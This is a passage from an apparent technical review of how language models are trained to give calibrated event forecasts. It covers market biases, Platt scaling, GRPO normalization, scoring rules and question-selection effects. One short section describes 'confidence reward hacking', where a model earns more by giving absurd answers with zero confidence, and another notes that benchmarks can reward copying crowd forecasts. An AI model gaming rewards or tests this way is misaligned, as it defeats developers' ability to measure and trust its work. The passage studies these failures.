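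| Mixed beliefs | None for a single forecast, but an average of several can be too close to 50% |
| Tied-up money | None, because the forecaster stakes nothing while it waits |
| Fees | None |
| Informed counterparties | None, because nobody chooses which forecasts to bet against |

Bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots partly to protect themselves from well-informed customers, who choose which bets to make. A forecaster in training answers every question on a list that somebody else drew up, so its forecasts don't need this protection. A company that used the forecasts to offer bets would face the bookmaker's problem, but it could add a margin to the odds without changing the forecasts.

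Mixed beliefs are the most likely of these causes to reappear, because a language model may give a different probability each time it answers the same question. Developers often average the answers to improve accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researches each question ten times. On 498 questions, averaging the ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140.

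Averaging answers cancels random errors, but if the answers rely on different evidence, it also compresses the forecasts, as it does with traders' opinions. Training each answer on outcomes doesn't solve this, because the compression arises when the developer later combines the answers.

### Errors in the starting model

Before any training on outcomes, a language model already has habits in how it states probabilities. The evidence conflicts on what those habits are.

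Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged. A model might give 60% when the evidence justified 85%, and it would often give 95% when the outcome was certain, to allow for something unexpected. The researchers suspect this comes from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers.

Alur and colleagues corrected the hedging with Platt scaling, which applies the calibration line from the first section to each forecast. Developers usually fit the line to past outcomes, but the team took a slope of √3, about 1.73, from earlier research to avoid tailoring the correction to their test questions. This slope turns a forecast of 70% into 81% and a forecast of 90% into 98%. The correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A slope of 2.27 would have worked best, which implies more compression than in any of the subject and horizon groups shown for Kalshi.

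Human feedback probably doesn't explain all of the compression. Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecasts of superforecasters, and the best slope was 1.72. Nobody had trained the superforecasters to please a rater, so some of the compression could come from combining several people's forecasts. The ten-run average could be compressed for the same reason.

Dai and colleagues found the opposite fault, overconfidence, when they asked seven models for probabilities on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table shows how Platt scaling changed the results for four of the models. They fitted the scaling to earlier questions and applied it to the probabilities instead of their log-odds.

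| Model | Calibration error, as stated | After Platt scaling | Brier score, as stated | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.146 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.185 | 0.151 |

Only 17% of the questions resolved yes, so answering 17% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.141, better than any of the four models before scaling. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that most questions resolve no.

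Both findings can be right, because the two groups tested different setups. Alur and colleagues' system searched the news and averaged ten forecasts, while Dai and colleagues took one direct answer from each model. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten answers from Qwen3-32B, its calibration error fell from 0.111 to 0.097, which is consistent with averaging pulling overconfident forecasts toward the middle. Whether forecasts are compressed or overconfident therefore depends on the whole system, including its searches and how it combines answers.

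A correction that suits one system can harm another. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), Platt scaling caused a 1.68% worse Brier score for forecasts by GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. A correction also may not transfer between sets of questions for the same model. Dai and colleagues' fitted scaling raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error on Kalshi questions from 0.097 to 0.148.

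One response is to adjust for the source of each question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits one slope to questions from nine sources but gives each source its own intercept, with a penalty that keeps the intercepts from spreading far apart when there is little data. This can correct a source where forecasts run too high, but because all the sources share the slope, it can't correct forecasts that are too close to 50% in politics and too extreme in weather.

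Such corrections help less when a model has been trained for a forecasting task. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models. The scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four untrained models, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the three trained ones, which were better calibrated at the start. On Metaculus and Polymarket questions, Platt scaling raised the calibration error of the outcome-trained Qwen3-32B from 0.046 to 0.061.

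### Leaning toward yes, no or good news

A model's forecasts may also be biased in one direction regardless of the evidence. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. If language models had the same bias, they would overestimate the probability of any event a question mentions.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this habit, arguing that an earlier test was too small and its questions ambiguous. (A "yes" to "don't you agree?" can be unclear.) Across 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, models leaned toward "no" in English, the opposite of the human pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no". Neither paper tested forecasts of real events, so the evidence is indirect.

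Optimism is a different error. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models gave good outcomes too high a probability relative to bad ones. The two exceptions, both from Anthropic, were pessimistic. To test whether the bias comes from human writing or from later training, *OptimismBench* compared chat models with their base models, which have learned only to continue text. Later training reduced the bias in all five Qwen pairs and increased the optimism in all four Llama pairs. The bias in the model a developer starts with therefore depends partly on how its maker turned it into an assistant.

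Ordinary recalibration can miss this kind of bias. Suppose a model gives a ceasefire a 65% chance of holding when the true chance is 60%. If the question is instead whether the ceasefire will break, the model gives 35% when the true chance is 40%. With equal numbers of questions worded each way, the errors cancel and the average forecast is right. Training on outcomes can correct both errors, because the model can learn from a question's wording whether its forecast is likely to be too high or too low.

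Forecasts for the two versions of a question may also fail to add up to 100%. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about events and their opposites separately, its answers often conflicted. They trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them, which reduced the conflict between opposites by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.67%. This suggests much of the benefit came from evidence the system had found for one version of the question and missed for another.

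### Market prices as training targets

Some developers train models to match market prices instead of outcomes. The main argument is that outcomes are noisy. If an event has a 60% chance, its outcome counts as either 0% or 100%, which is 60 or 40 points from the true chance. A price of 55 cents is only five points off. To estimate the chance that accurately from outcomes, you would need to average about 96 independent events with the same chance. Prices are also available before the event, so developers don't have to wait for questions to resolve.

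But the errors in outcomes cancel out over many questions, while a systematic error in prices does not. When the price is the target, the reward is highest when the forecast equals the price, so more training only brings the forecasts closer to the prices. Suppose a market's prices have a calibration slope of 1.3 in the regression that Le used. A model that copies those prices exactly is compared with the same outcomes, so its slope is also 1.3.

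The model usually has to predict the price from news about the event. It can average out some of the random errors in individual prices, but it will still learn any error that similar contracts share, such as the compression of political prices.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) tested how much the noise in outcomes matters. Levy used grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. He rewarded one version of a small model for getting close to the answer and another for getting close to a simulated outcome. If the answer was 40, the simulated outcome had a 40% chance of being 100 and was otherwise 0.

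After 512 examples, the version trained on the answers got about 75% of the problems right, and the version trained on simulated outcomes got about 65%. The gap was four times the standard deviation between runs. A third version, rewarded only for using the correct format, got about 67.5%, so training on the noisy outcomes seems to have been slightly worse than training with no information about the answers.

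This experiment overstates the case for prices. It compares training on outcomes with training on exact probabilities, which no market provides, and 512 examples are few for learning from random outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also says a feature of the training algorithm weakened his results for outcomes.

Levy then trained models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Each model received a summary of relevant news and a higher reward for a forecast closer to the current price. A model with 1.5 billion parameters finished with an average log score of −0.415 against the prices, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. The models he had trained earlier on resolved questions, which could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, ended up answering 50% to every question.

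Small models can evidently learn to imitate a market. It is less clear whether they also learned to forecast events, because Levy measured success by agreement with market prices. A model that corrected the market's bias would have scored worse on his test than one that copied it.

One developer trained models on Polymarket prices, then switched to outcomes. Training on prices was more stable, but it passed on the market's limits and biases. The models also improved quickly on heavily traded questions but did poorly on other kinds. The developer suspects that popular questions attract so much online commentary that a model learns to find other people's forecasts, which doesn't help with questions few people discuss.

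After the switch, a version of the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1 beat much larger commercial models on 100 questions from a Metaculus contest. By then the developer had also given the model better tools for researching past events without seeing their outcomes, so the tools may have contributed as much to the improvement as the new target did. Still, the result shows that a model can learn despite the noise in outcomes, although Levy's early attempts might suggest otherwise.

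### Combining outcomes with human forecasts

Developers can also train models on both outcomes and market prices. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this because training only on prices would make it hard for a model to beat the market.

Some ways of combining the two encourage a forecaster to copy the market price. The paper describes an earlier method that accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct. If it did not happen, the same rule would accept forecasts from 45% to 60%. Only a forecast of exactly 60% is correct either way, so copying the price is the safest strategy.

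Another option is to reward accuracy on outcomes but add a penalty for moving away from the price. Suppose the price is 10%, the true chance is 6%, and the squared distances from the outcome and the price count equally. The forecast that scores best on average is then 8%, two points above the true chance. Training on more outcomes would reduce noise but would not remove that error.

Dai and colleagues' calibrator is the most detailed test of human forecasts as a training target. This small language model takes a question and another model's forecast, and outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution is a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. Its average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast.

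One part of the training rewards the calibrator when the average of its range gets a good log score on the outcome. But this provides little information about how wide the range should be, since a narrow range around 60% and a wide one with the same average get the same score. The other part therefore rewards the calibrator for matching a range of human opinion. For Metaculus questions, this is the spread of individual forecasts. Polymarket has no such record, so Dai and colleagues used the prices over the life of each contract.

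Without human forecasts, the calibrator lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.128. Adding human forecasts lowered it further, to 0.125. Across all seven models, human forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.001 to 0.003 and made the calibrator better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. They did not reliably improve calibration. Calibration error fell for four models and rose for three, and all of these changes were small enough to be variation between training runs.

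Dai and colleagues then deliberately moved every human forecast halfway to 50%. The calibration error for Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.036 to 0.174, even though the calibrator was also learning from outcomes. Its ability to rank events barely changed. This is the clearest experimental evidence that human forecasts compressed toward 50% can make a trained forecaster's probabilities worse, and that adding outcomes to the training does not fully prevent this.

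But the distortion was much larger than a typical market bias. It turned a forecast of 10% into 30%, while a market with a slope of 1.3 would price an event with a 10% chance at about 16 cents. The undistorted human forecasts were also far more accurate than the models. Their Brier score on the test questions was 0.061, though this overstates their advantage because some of the Polymarket prices are from shortly before the questions resolved. When human forecasts are this informative, a developer may reasonably accept a small bias to get that information.

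### Past win rates in American football

Some events repeat often enough to provide a training target that is less noisy than a single outcome and doesn't come from bettors. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate win probabilities during National Football League games. Rewarding the model based on each game's result failed because the results were too noisy, and the training made its written reasoning incoherent.

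They replaced each game's result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. If teams won 70 of 100 past games from that position, the model's target is 70%, whoever wins the current game. With 100 past games, the typical error in this target is less than five percentage points, compared with 30 or 70 for a single result. To protect the model's reasoning, they either had the model give a probability directly or kept the training from changing the part of its output that contained the reasoning.

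When it answered directly, a 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading commercial model without special training. The market's Brier score was still slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live game information that the model did not receive.

Bookmakers' odds on the winners of American football games have the usual favorite-longshot bias, so matching the market's calibration doesn't prove that the model was unbiased. But the model did not learn that bias from the odds, because its target came only from past results. The method's weakness is that it needs many comparable situations. Football teams often lead by three points with five minutes left, but few elections or wars are similar enough to provide a useful win rate. Grouping dissimilar events would give each one the group's average chance.

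### Prices and commentary as evidence

A forecaster that never trains on prices may still read them, much as racetrack bettors see the morning line. The effect depends on whether it has learned to correct the prices it reads.

Giving a model market prices as evidence is much safer than training it to match them. Suppose political contracts at 70 cents pay out 83% of the time, as in the earlier example from Kalshi. A model rewarded for matching prices learns to forecast 70%, while one that is given the price but rewarded on outcomes can learn to forecast 83%, because that gets the best expected score. It needs enough resolved questions to learn this, and it has to learn separate corrections for different subjects and time horizons, since a 70-cent weather contract may be overpriced.

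A model without such training may use prices badly. Alur and colleagues gave their system different information on 76 questions from prediction markets and other forecasting sites.

| Information | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither news search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price given to the model, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone, with no model | 0.096 |
| News search, no price | 0.085 |
| News search and price | 0.075 |

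Without news, the model forecast better when it saw the market price, but it would have done better still by repeating that price. With news, it added some information beyond the price. On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, where lower is better. The best weighted average of the two gave the market about two-thirds of the weight and scored 0.106.

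Prices are worth using, but averaging them with a model's forecasts does not remove their bias. If the price is 70%, the model's forecast is 72% and the true chance is 80%, every weighted average of the two is between 70% and 72%. The developer would then have to move the result further from 50%, using outcomes to decide how far.

Some developers hide prices during training to make the model do its own research. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an agent on resolved Polymarket questions with a reward based on the Brier score. The agent could search for evidence from before a cutoff date but could not use tools that report market prices. Hiding prices removes the easiest way to copy the market, but it also withholds information that would improve many forecasts.

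Prices may still reach the model through news reports. Levy searched the 1,024 news summaries prepared for his models and found the current Polymarket price, or a figure close to it, in eight. Another ten contained out-of-date prices. A search for numbers would miss a report that calls a candidate the clear favorite, but that report also conveys the market's estimate. The same report could contain a journalist's or an expert's own misjudgment of an unlikely event.

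Tests can encourage copying too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that ForecastBench has used the crowd's forecast as the standard for unresolved questions. A system that finds and repeats the crowd's forecast gets a perfect score on those questions. If the crowd forecasts 10% and the true chance is 6%, a system that correctly forecasts 6% scores worse.

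## How the training algorithm distorts forecasts

A proper scoring rule favors the true probability, but the algorithm that converts scores into adjustments to the model's weights can make training reward a different forecast. One popular algorithm, in its original form, makes forecasts overconfident, which is the opposite of the favorite-longshot bias.

### Group-normalized rewards

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. Applied to forecasting, it has five steps:

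1. The model answers the same question several times, often between 4 and 16. Each answer has its own written reasoning and may end in a different probability.
2. A program scores each answer against the outcome, for example with the Brier score's sign reversed.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The result is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer beat the average.
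4. The program divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

The third step stops surprising outcomes from counting against every answer. If an event with a 5% chance happens, all the answers score badly, and training favors those that scored least badly. The fourth step puts questions on a common scale, so that a few questions with widely scattered scores don't dominate. This step does more harm in forecasting than in mathematics, because the spread of scores depends on which outcome happens to occur, while a given answer to a mathematics problem is either always right or always wrong.

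Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model gives two answers, 70% and 90%.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the 70% answer | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for the 90% answer | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of the 90% answer | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Same advantage after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Before dividing by the standard deviation, the 90% answer has an expected advantage of −0.02, so training correctly makes it less likely. With two answers, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, which is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. Dividing by it gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap. The 90% answer scores higher 70% of the time, so its expected advantage becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes it more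 likely. A 99% answer would outscore the 90% answer just as often, so training keeps pushing the forecasts higher.

Larger groups are less crude but can drift the same way. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that training favors when the group is large. For a yes-or-no question, their formula amounts to:

favored odds = true odds × (spread of scores if no) / (spread of scores if yes)

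When the answers cluster closely around a forecast p, the spread of their Brier scores is proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it does not. Dividing by the spread therefore multiplies the true odds by p/(1 − p), the odds of the forecast itself. If the answers cluster around the true 70%, training favors odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. Combining two separate pieces of evidence for 70% gives the same result, so dividing by the spread in effect counts the evidence twice. Once the answers have moved to 84%, the favored probability is 93%, and it continues toward 100%. Forecasts for unlikely events drift toward 0% in the same way.

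Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the ratio of the spreads is the same.

The distortion sometimes favors a forecast that is less extreme than the true chance. If the true chance is 70% but the answers cluster around 40%, the favored probability is 61%. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

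### Training with and without the division

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) invented 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true chance, and trained a miniature model that could answer only with a whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Under standard GRPO, the model ended up answering 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category below. Its answers matched the true chances when GRPO no longer divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

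They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to estimate the chance that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The outcomes came from real experiments. The reward in both tests was the log score.

| Test | Calibration error with the division | Without it | Accuracy with the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented questions | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
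| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy, meaning how often the forecast was on the right side of 50%, hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other training algorithms that don't divide by the spread also produced well-calibrated models. The gene result may overstate the problem a careful developer would see. The GRPO model's score on validation questions began falling early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training it to see where the forecasts would end up.

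Ye and colleagues made the same comparison on questions about world events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that searched a news archive before answering, on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested it on 230 later ones. Most events had several possible outcomes, so their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all outcomes and can reach 2. After training on the log score, the model's Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made it worse. When they trained on the Brier score instead, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, though roughly half of that gap came from invalid answers, which were more common with the division.

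Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already run into the problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions using the Brier score. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the 0–10% or 90–100% bins, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. In one answer, the model wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." Without the division in GRPO, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those two bins.

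Extreme forecasts can be right, since many Polymarket questions have lopsided odds, and making 7.9% of forecasts extreme could even be too few. But a forecast of exactly 0% is always wrong for an event that could still happen.

Dropping the division also made the model sometimes switch to Chinese mid-answer or write gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both, along with 100,000 automatically generated training questions. With these changes, one model put 13.1% of its forecasts in the extreme bins. The table compares the final models with the market on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. ReMax is another training algorithm that does not divide by the spread.

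| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from 2024 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The market was clearly more accurate than any of the models, although simulated trades based on the trained models' forecasts made a profit. The difference in calibration is less certain. The 95% interval for the ReMax model's calibration error is 0.041 to 0.082, so the model may have been as well calibrated as the market.

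In *Future-as-Label*, which used the log score, Turtel and colleagues again left out the division. Training reduced Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104 on 293 Metaculus questions. Training on outcomes therefore doesn't have to cause overconfidence, and the remedy is to leave out the division.

### Why a correction for market prices makes this worse

A model that counts its evidence twice has log-odds twice as large as they should be, which gives a calibration slope of 0.5. Most betting markets have slopes above 1. Suppose the model forecasts 84% for an event with a 70% chance. A developer who assumed it had inherited the favorite-longshot bias, and multiplied its log-odds by a typical market correction of 1.3, would move the forecast to 90%.

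The two errors could also mask each other. A model that learned compressed probabilities from market prices and was then trained with the division might have a slope near 1, but only by luck, and further training would move it away from 1.

Recalibrating afterward with the right slope works only if the forecasts still differ from one another. On Bereket and Leskovec's invented questions, the model gave 99% both to categories with a true chance of 55% and to categories with a true chance of 95%. A correction could lower both to about 75%, but the two would still get the same forecast. Ye and colleagues' model had less of this problem because training mainly harmed its calibration, not its ability to separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing training on outcomes with using a separate calibrator, with equal data and computing power for each.

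### Rewards for correct answers

Models can also become overconfident before anyone trains them to forecast. Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics and code with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. This reward does not train a model to distinguish a guess from a certainty. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation has a similar effect on a pair of forecasts, because the forecast closer to the outcome gets the same normalized reward however much closer it is.

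In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how training a model only to be correct harms its calibration. They used questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.37. When they subtracted a Brier penalty for misstated confidence from the reward, the error fell to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%.

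The effects partly carried over to six other sets of questions. Calibration error on these was 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the penalty. A forecaster built on a reasoning model may therefore start out overconfident, although later training and how developers combine its answers can change that.

For open-ended questions, such as who will win an election, the model chooses an answer as well as a probability, and the choice of penalty matters more. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. With one point for correctness and a Brier penalty, giving that answer with 30% confidence scores 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average. An absurd answer with 0% confidence scores zero, so the model does better by giving its best answer. With a log-score penalty, the best answer averages 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the absurd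 answer scores higher. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen on ordinary datasets. It cannot happen on a yes-or-no question where the model only gives a probability.

Tan and colleagues also show that rewards can favor the same forecast but penalize mistakes differently. The Brier score penalizes overshooting the true chance by 20 points as much as undershooting it by 20. One of their alternatives gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. A perfectly trained model would still forecast 70%. In their experiments, however, models trained on rewards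 that penalize overconfidence more tended to be less confident than models trained on rewards that penalize underconfidence more.

### Rare events under the Brier and log scores

Even with a sound training algorithm, the Brier score provides little signal about rare events, as the earlier example of a 5-cent contract showed. For an event with a 1% chance, the table shows how much each of several wrong forecasts worsens the average Brier score compared with a forecast of 1%, and the return to a bettor who pays a price equal to that forecast.

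| Forecast for a 1% event | Expected Brier cost | Expected log-score cost | Average return at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.014 | +900% |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 | −67% |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 | −80% |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 | −90% |

A two-point error adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score wherever it occurs. Under the log score, forecasting 3% for a 1% event adds more than eleven times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 52% for a 50% event. The two scores differ most when forecasts are too low. Forecasting 0% for a 1% event makes the expected log penalty infinite but adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, which may help explain why Turtel and colleagues' first model could give so many zeros.

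The log score doesn't reduce the data needed to detect the error, though. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 3% for events that happen 1% of the time. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about 400 independent questions with the Brier score and about 580 with the log score. The log score helps when training mixes rare events with other questions, because it gives errors on rare events more relative weight than the Brier score does.

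Infinite penalties would disrupt training, so developers limit them, but some ways of doing this reward forecasters for misstating probabilities. Ye and colleagues treated the probability of the actual outcome as at least 0.1% when computing the log score, and they prove that this version is no longer proper. Someone who says 0% gets a perfect score when the event doesn't happen and a limited penalty when it does. For any event with a chance below about 0.27%, saying 0% therefore scores better on average than giving the true probability. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues instead limited the forecast itself to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which removes the extra reward for saying 0%.

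### Five scoring rules compared

All proper scoring rules favor the same forecast in theory, so the choice between them matters only because training is imperfect. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters. The researchers trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different rule for each copy. None of the training runs divided by the spread. The researchers then tested the models on 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes, and scored five answers to each.

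Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two rules belong to the beta family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight around 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) puts it around 50%. The Brier score weights the whole scale equally.

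| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 |

Every rule improved the model, and four of the five gave similar Brier scores. Beta(8,8) did worst and left the calibration error almost as high as before training, as one might expect from a rule that gives little weight to errors far from 50%. The log score and Beta(2,8), which put more weight on low probabilities, gave the lowest calibration errors. But we can learn little from these figures about the rarest events, because the calibration measure puts all forecasts below 10% in one bin, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

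Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three parts. Bias is the tendency of forecasts to be too high or too low overall. Information is the part of their variation that is correlated with outcomes, and noise is the rest. The table gives each part's estimated contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the trained model did worse on that part.

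| Rule used in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The largest gain usually came from reducing bias. All the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one, so part of what they learned was probably that most of these questions resolve no. The bias that training reduced differs from the favorite-longshot bias, in which errors on longshots and favorites can cancel when averaged.

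The log-trained and Brier-trained models scored almost the same, but the log-trained model gave steadier forecasts, while the Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more information about which events would happen. A user who acts on a single forecast might prefer the log-trained model, and one who can average several might prefer the Brier-trained model.

Some of these differences are fragile because each model in the main comparison was trained only once. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of these two rules, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), reversing the original order. Their average calibration error was also lower (0.043 against 0.066), but the worst log-trained model was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained one. The difference between more information and less noise remained when training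 was repeated.

The average length of the models' answers also varied widely, from 363 tokens (pieces of words) under the spherical score to 2,692 under Beta(8,8), so the models did not have equal computing power. Turtel and colleagues used the same training settings for every scoring rule, and a rule that did badly might have done better with settings chosen for it.

### Averaging answers from one model

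Averaging several answers to the same question removes some of the noise. For the Brier-trained model, taking the median of five answers improved the Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610. The untrained model improved about twice as much, from 0.1861 to 0.1788. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten GPT-5.1 forecasts that used news searches and improved the score from 0.152 to 0.142. The gains shrink as more answers are added. Alur and colleagues found a sharp improvement up to five answers and only a modest one from five to fifteen.

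Averaging compresses people's forecasts toward 50% when their evidence differs. This should be less of a problem for answers from one model, since they come from the same weights and often the same articles. If that shared evidence justifies 70% and the model's answers vary by chance from 50% to 90%, the average of 70% is right. The 90% answers are overconfident, because such events happen only 70% of the time. Averaging raises the calibration slope in both cases, but it may raise it only to 1 for a model's noisy answers, while it can raise it well above 1 for people with separate evidence.

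Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds can leave some compression even when the answers share all their evidence. For example, suppose two answers are 96% and 77%, which are about one unit of log-odds above and below 90%. Averaging the probabilities gives 86%, while averaging the log-odds gives 90%.

Taking the median of several answers has a small measured effect on calibration. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues found that the median of seven answers from the untrained Qwen3-32B had a better Brier score on Metaculus questions than a single answer, but a slightly higher calibration error (0.229 instead of 0.218). For the Brier-trained model in the five-rule comparison, the median of five answers raised the error from 0.057 to 0.060. Calibration error doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too extreme from forecasts that are too moderate, so neither increase shows whether the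 forecasts became compressed.

Alur and colleagues' system needed a steeper correction than the superforecasters did, which seems to contradict the idea that a model's answers need less stretching than people's. But the system's individual forecasts were already too cautious, and its runs may have found different evidence because each did its own research.

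## How the choice of resolved questions distorts forecasts

Even a sound training algorithm learns only from the questions it gets, so a forecaster can be calibrated on its training questions and biased on different kinds of questions that people ask later. The model trained in Turtel and colleagues' *Future-as-Label* had a calibration error of 0.104 on the 293 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.060 on 500 new questions of the kind it was trained on. Sampling noise may explain some of the gap, since it tends to raise measured calibration error more in smaller samples.

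### Questions that resolve early

Suppose that in January a platform lists 1,000 questions, each asking whether some event will happen by the end of the year. Each event has a 20% chance, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 100 of the events have happened and their questions have resolved yes. None has resolved no, because the other 900 events could still happen before the year ends. A developer who collected the resolved questions at that point would get only yes answers, and a model trained on them would learn that these events always happen.

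In practice, a training set also contains questions whose deadlines have passed. If we add 1,000 similar questions with a June deadline, of which 100 resolve yes and 900 no, 18% of the resolved questions are yes. That is close to the correct rate of 15% for all 2,000 questions, so the distortion is hard to see in the base rate. But the model can still learn to predict yes when a question's wording gives a December deadline.

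Questions about whether something will last have the opposite problem, because they can resolve early only as no. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can infer from a 2025 grading date that the answer is no. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason.

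The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the collection date. Turtel and colleagues (2025) limited their test set to questions scheduled to close by the time they built it. They describe this limit only for the test set, so their 10,000 Polymarket training questions may have included questions that resolved early. If so, training would have pushed forecasts toward yes for events with distant deadlines.

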